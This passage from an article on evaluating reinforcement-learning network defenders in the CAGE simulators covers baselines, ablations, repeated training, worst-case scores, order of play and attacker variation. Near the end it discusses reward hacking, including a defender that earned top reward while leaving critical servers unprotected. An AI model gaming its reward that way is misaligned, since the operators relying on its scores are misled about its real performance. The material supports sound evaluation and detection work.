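| 2. Remove one observation field or reward term at a time | A part that does nothing, or an input the agent should not need | Results stay the same, or collapse without an input that no real sensor supplies | Drop the useless part, or replace the input with a realistic one |
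| 3. Count actions and compromises on each host | Reward hacking or wasted actions | High reward alongside a neglected server or an action that rarely works | The reward, or the code behind the action |
| 4. Train many times and average the worst cases | Unreliable training or rare disasters | Large differences between runs, or a few terrible episodes | Training length and settings, or the choice of agent |
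| 5. Change the order of play | Dependence on the simulator's timing | The score falls when the other side moves first | The order used in training, or how the simulator handles time |
| 6. Bring in unfamiliar attackers | A defence that fits only one opponent | Losses rise far above those of a defender prepared for the new attacker | The range of attackers in training |
| 7. Move to a higher-fidelity network | Simulator artefacts | The same actions produce different results or alerts | The simulator, followed by retraining |

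### Agents that have learned nothing

A random agent's score shows how much the environment contributes by itself. McFadden and colleagues ran a random agent in a task where an agent edits a report of a program's behaviour until a malware detector misclassifies it. Random edits achieved a large part of what the trained agents did, so much of the trained agents' success came from the list of possible edits that people had written. In 15 of the 66 papers they reviewed, it was unclear whether the trained agent improved on what the environment contributed by itself, and in another 18 it was only partly clear.

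A do-nothing agent gives a second reference point, and a simple rule gives a more demanding one. Emerson and colleagues used three scripted defenders to check MiniCAGE against the original simulator: one did nothing, one responded by restoring machines and one by placing decoys. A trained agent that cannot beat the restoring script or the decoy script is hard to justify, since a script is easier to inspect.

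Designers can also use scripts to test the simulator before training starts. They work out the observations and rewards for a short sequence of actions by hand, then compare them with the program's output. CAGE 2's largest penalty is a good candidate for this test. According to the developer guide that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the 10-point penalty for disrupting the operational server continues at every step until blue restores the server, even if red does not repeat the action. If red disrupts the server in step 21 of 100 and then stops, and blue never restores it, blue loses 800 points. If the penalty applied only once per disruption, blue would lose 10. An ordinary episode would not expose the difference because the scripted attackers keep repeating the disruption.

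This kind of check requires a complete description of the reward, which 10 of the 66 reviewed papers did not give. It might have caught several faults that Emerson and colleagues found in the original CAGE 2 code:

- The simulator identified a decoy file-transfer server as a decoy web server.
- One type of decoy could not come off a host once it was there.
- Some hosts resisted exploits that should have worked on them.
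- Remove always reported success.

An observer could easily mistake the last fault for a weakness in the agent. A competent agent would learn to ignore a signal that never changes, but the observer might conclude that the agent had failed to detect its own mistakes.

### Removing one part at a time

Hiding an input from a trained agent, as Foley and colleagues did in CAGE 2, shows how much that agent relies on it. The designer has to train new agents without the input to find out whether the task requires it. Removing each of six observation fields and four reward terms in turn, with five training runs per variant, would take 50 runs, plus five for the full design. The designer should compare variants using measures other than the reward, because removing a penalty raises the total reward even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

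Two MiniCAGE studies show why it helps to change one thing at a time. Bates and colleagues' agents lost about 99 points per episode when they trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward against the B-line attacker. McFadden and colleagues' agents lost 19 with the same reward, attacker and learning algorithm. However, they received 78 numbers, including past scans and available decoys, instead of 52, and chose from 53 actions instead of 145, because MiniCAGE can pick the best decoy for each host automatically. Either change could explain much of the gap, as could differences in the order of play, the episode length or the training settings, and the two results are not enough to tell which did.

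Removing one input at a time can miss redundancy. If two fields carry the same information, agents do well when either one is removed but badly when both are. Stopping the comparison too early can be worse, because it can reverse the result. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP, the graph-based CAGE 4 defender, with and without its check for busy agents on four matched pairs of random seeds. In all four pairs, the version without the check was ahead after 100 updates but behind from 200 updates onward.

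### Counting actions and compromises

Hicks and colleagues recommend examining what happens on the network in addition to the reward. This includes which hosts the attacker reaches, how often, and where the defender acts most. The simulator has this information even when the agent does not receive it.

Claypoole applied this approach to two leading CAGE 2 contest entries. The defenders usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps of the exploit, which is a more useful description than a score of −15. But some important actions had no effect between 40% and 99% of the time. The total reward doesn't reflect these wasted actions because most CAGE 2 actions carry no penalty.

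An odd count can reflect how the simulator works rather than a mistake by the agent. According to the developer guide, Remove fails when the attacker has exploited a service that runs under the "root" or "SYSTEM" account. The guide lists only one service each for the enterprise server Ent0 and the four operational machines, and it runs as root, so Remove should never work on those five machines. A defender that always restores Ent0 without trying Remove has learned how the simulator behaves, though a real network may behave differently.

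The counts must cover the actions the simulator carried out, not the commands the agent sent. When the CAGE 4 simulator discards a command because the agent is busy, the standard evaluation record lists Sleep and omits the original command.

Rice and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their rule for sending extra Restore commands. Against an attacker that focuses on causing damage, the rule recovered 49% of the extra loss with KEEP but only 14% with H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender, so they concluded that the hierarchical design was harder to direct. But only 36% of the commands sent to H-MARL Expert had been carried out, compared with 61% for KEEP. When the rule waited until each agent was free, it recovered 67% with KEEP and 59% with H-MARL Expert, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

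Accuracy figures also need care, because they are hard to interpret without the number of restores. By KEEP's own criterion, one hand-written defender restored the right machine 65% of the time, compared with 46% for KEEP. The hand-written defender still scored 333 points worse when it did not wait for agents to be free, almost entirely because of the penalties for its many Restore commands.

### Repeated training and the worst cases

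Training the same design twice can produce two very different agents. Of the 66 papers in McFadden and colleagues' review, 38 did not discuss multiple training runs, and six addressed the issue only partly. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. In 28 of the papers, they also found no evidence that performance had levelled off before training stopped. In their own MiniCAGE test, which trained 20 agents per setting, agents in two of the four settings were still improving after 2.5 million steps. Comparing the settings at that point would partly measure how fast the agents learn.

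For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training program and ran it for the recommended length with three random seeds. The resulting defenders' average scores ranged from −317 to −190. The published version scored −191 when they retested it, so it is closer to the best of these runs than to a typical one.

A single trained agent's score also varies from one evaluation to the next. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the random events in the environment but not the agent's own random choices, which account for about 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 6.3 points, yet only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the challenge leaderboard. If the runner-up varies as much as KEEP does, each defender would need about 1,500 episodes before a gap that small reached two standard errors. KEEP's own evaluation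 program can't supply these episodes when it runs in parallel, because with 12 workers it repeats the same 12 scenarios at most, however many episodes the user requests.

For a defender, the average matters less than how bad the bad episodes are. Conditional value at risk measures this by averaging the worst cases. Bates and colleagues use the worst 5%:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_{0.05}\,]$$

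X is the score, and VaR₀.₀₅ is the score that separates the worst 5% of cases from the rest. Suppose two defenders each play 100 episodes:

1. Defender A scores −16 in 95 episodes and −22 in the other five, for an average of −16.3.
2. Defender B scores −10 in 95 episodes. Its other five scores are −80, −95, −110, −135 and −180, for an overall average of −15.5.
3. The worst 5% of 100 episodes is five episodes, so A's conditional value at risk is −22.
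4. B's is (−80 − 95 − 110 − 135 − 180) / 5 = −120.

B has the better average but does very badly in one episode in 20. For measures where lower is better, such as the ground truth score, the calculation uses the highest 5% instead.

Sample size limits how useful this number is to a designer. Bates and colleagues tested each agent for 1,000 episodes, so the worst 5% for one agent is 50 episodes. But they trained only 25 agents per reward, so the worst 5% of agents is barely more than one. It is therefore better to report the worst agent separately from the worst episodes of an ordinary agent. A designer can easily discard a bad agent before deployment, but whichever agent they keep will still have bad episodes.

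### Changing the order of play

Attackers and defenders on a real network don't take turns, so a good defender should not depend on who moves first. McFadden and colleagues trained MiniCAGE defenders with red first, with blue first, and with a random order, then tested each kind under every order:

| Order in training | Tested with red first | Tested with blue first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
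| Red first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Blue first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The defenders trained with blue moving first did very well when tested in that order, but their losses rose from 17.2 to 72.7 points when red moved first. The limits of the Remove action probably explain the difference. Suppose red exploits a user machine at the end of one step and the defender observes it. If blue moves first in the next step, it can use Remove to evict the intruder before it gains root access. If red moves first, it gains root access before blue can act, and only Restore will work. A defender trained with red moving first would learn to use Restore, which works in either order. Counting how often the defenders use Remove and Restore under each order would test this explanation.

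Defenders trained with red first did better in random-order tests than defenders trained on the random order, scoring −18.3 compared with −24.6, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Training under the harder condition seems to have worked better than training on a mixture.

The published accounts disagree about which order CAGE 2 normally uses. McFadden and colleagues describe blue first as the original order when they present this experiment, but their appendix has red moving first. Bates and colleagues call red first the standard. The developer guide also has red acting first, after both sides choose their actions from the same state, but this is a cautious inference from examining the program. The guide's list of conflicts does not match any fixed order, because an escalation defeats a Remove in the same step, as it would if red moved first, while an exploit survives a Restore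 in the same step, as it would if blue moved first.

The documentary evidence therefore better supports saying that red acts first in CAGE 2, though that description is incomplete. According to CAGE Challenge's documentation, actions in CAGE 3 and CAGE 4 are conceptually simultaneous but run one after another in order of priority. A researcher can check the order in any version by having both sides act on the same machine in the same step and looking at the result.

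### Unfamiliar attackers

McFadden and colleagues ran a similar test with the two scripted attackers, keeping blue first throughout:

| Attacker in training | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The defender trained on B-line lost more than five times as many points to Meander as to B-line. McFadden and colleagues' results give only modest support to their recommendation to train against a mixture of attackers. Over an even mix of the two attackers, defenders trained on both averaged −60.2 and those trained on B-line alone averaged −61.4, which is no real difference. Compared with training on B-line alone, training on both improved the defender's score against its harder attacker from −104.1 to −79.2, but training on Meander alone improved the worse score equally well.

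The Meander defenders were also weak against the attacker they had trained on. They scored −61.0, while the retrained contest winner had reached about −17 in the older version of CAGE 2. Their poor result against B-line may therefore be due as much to incomplete training as to the change of opponent. In this case, the fourth test should come before the sixth.

Changing one property of the attacker at a time gives more information than swapping one script for another. Rice and colleagues built a harsher CAGE 4 attacker by adjusting probabilities in the standard one. The new attacker gains root access sooner, causes damage more often once it has that access, and prefers to return to machines it already controls. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. KEEP scored −317 against an attacker with the first two changes but no preference for particular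 machines, so most of the extra loss appeared only when the attacker kept returning to machines it held.

A large loss might only mean that the game has become harder, so this test also needs a reference defender. Rice and colleagues used a hand-written rule that reads the true state of the network. Their percentages imply that it scored about −275 against the harsher attacker, so a defender with full information could still largely protect the network. The gap between −275 and −1,116 must come from missing information, a poor policy, or both.

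Retraining can help to show whether a defender fails because its policy is poor or because its observation lacks the information it needs. Potteiger and colleagues gave their CAGE 2 attacker extra actions, including an exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. Retraining the defenders against the learned attackers significantly improved the defenders' scores and made those attackers succeed less often. The observation therefore still held enough information for a better policy, at least against those attackers.

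### A higher-fidelity network

Agents that perform equally well on an easy test can perform differently on a harder one. McFadden and colleagues trained two groups of agents to find database vulnerabilities in practice web applications. One group trained only on applications that accept any input, and the other also trained on applications that filter it. Both groups found about 88% of the vulnerabilities in the unfiltered applications. In the filtered ones, the group with broader training found 41% and the other found 30%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

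According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, the public release of CybORG contains only the simulator, and the developers have stopped work on the matching emulator. Anyone who wants to test a CAGE defender outside the simulator therefore has to build a network first.

Hicks and colleagues advise checking that observations, possible actions, changes of state and rewards all correspond between the simulator and the more realistic system. Running the same fixed list of actions in both and comparing the results step by step is more informative than comparing total rewards, which can match by chance. If a trained agent then fails on the realistic network, the designer can feed it the observations recorded there. Sensible choices would suggest that the actions work differently on that network, while strange ones would point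 to a problem with the observations.

Hicks and colleagues cite a UK defence programme that moved an agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The transfer had some success but took considerable engineering.

### Telling the faults apart

When a test turns up bad behaviour, the designer can first write down the behaviour they wanted and score it with the training reward. If it scores lower than the agent's behaviour, the reward is wrong, as with the intruder ignored during the last nine steps. If it scores higher, the agent has failed to learn it, and the designer can add the missing fact to the observation and retrain. The designer can use the true state for this experiment, even though no real sensor could supply it. An improvement would show that the agent lacked information.

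To look for an artefact, the designer can repeat the agent's actions in another version of the simulator, such as the corrected CAGE 2 code. If the agent loses points for an intruder in one version but not in the other, the program has a bug, even if the agent's response looks exactly like reward hacking. Modelling errors are common enough to justify this check. McFadden and colleagues found clear errors in 17 of the 66 papers they reviewed and minor ones in another six.

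Sometimes all three faults occur together. The officially documented CAGE 4 observation does not show whether an agent is busy, so a defender that relies on it has to keep track of its own actions or lose points for discarded Restore commands. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check for busy agents, KEEP lost another 100 points per episode, nearly all of them for such commands. A designer could prevent this loss by adding the busy signal to the observation, having the simulator hold commands until the agent is free, or penalizing only restores that start.

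Few clear cases of reward hacking by trained network defenders seem to have been published. McFadden and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a defender that locks every account, and Hicks and colleagues explain the danger without describing an agent that did it. The closest documented case is probably in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, where PPO earned the highest reward while leaving three critical servers undefended, but the researchers had deliberately removed those servers from the reward. Kunz and colleagues' defender kept ending episodes by breaking the availability limit, but this was not reward hacking, because each violation carried a 5,000-point penalty.

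The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that reward exploitation is rare. A defending agent that exploits its reward gets a high score, so a study that reports only the score would present the agent as a success.
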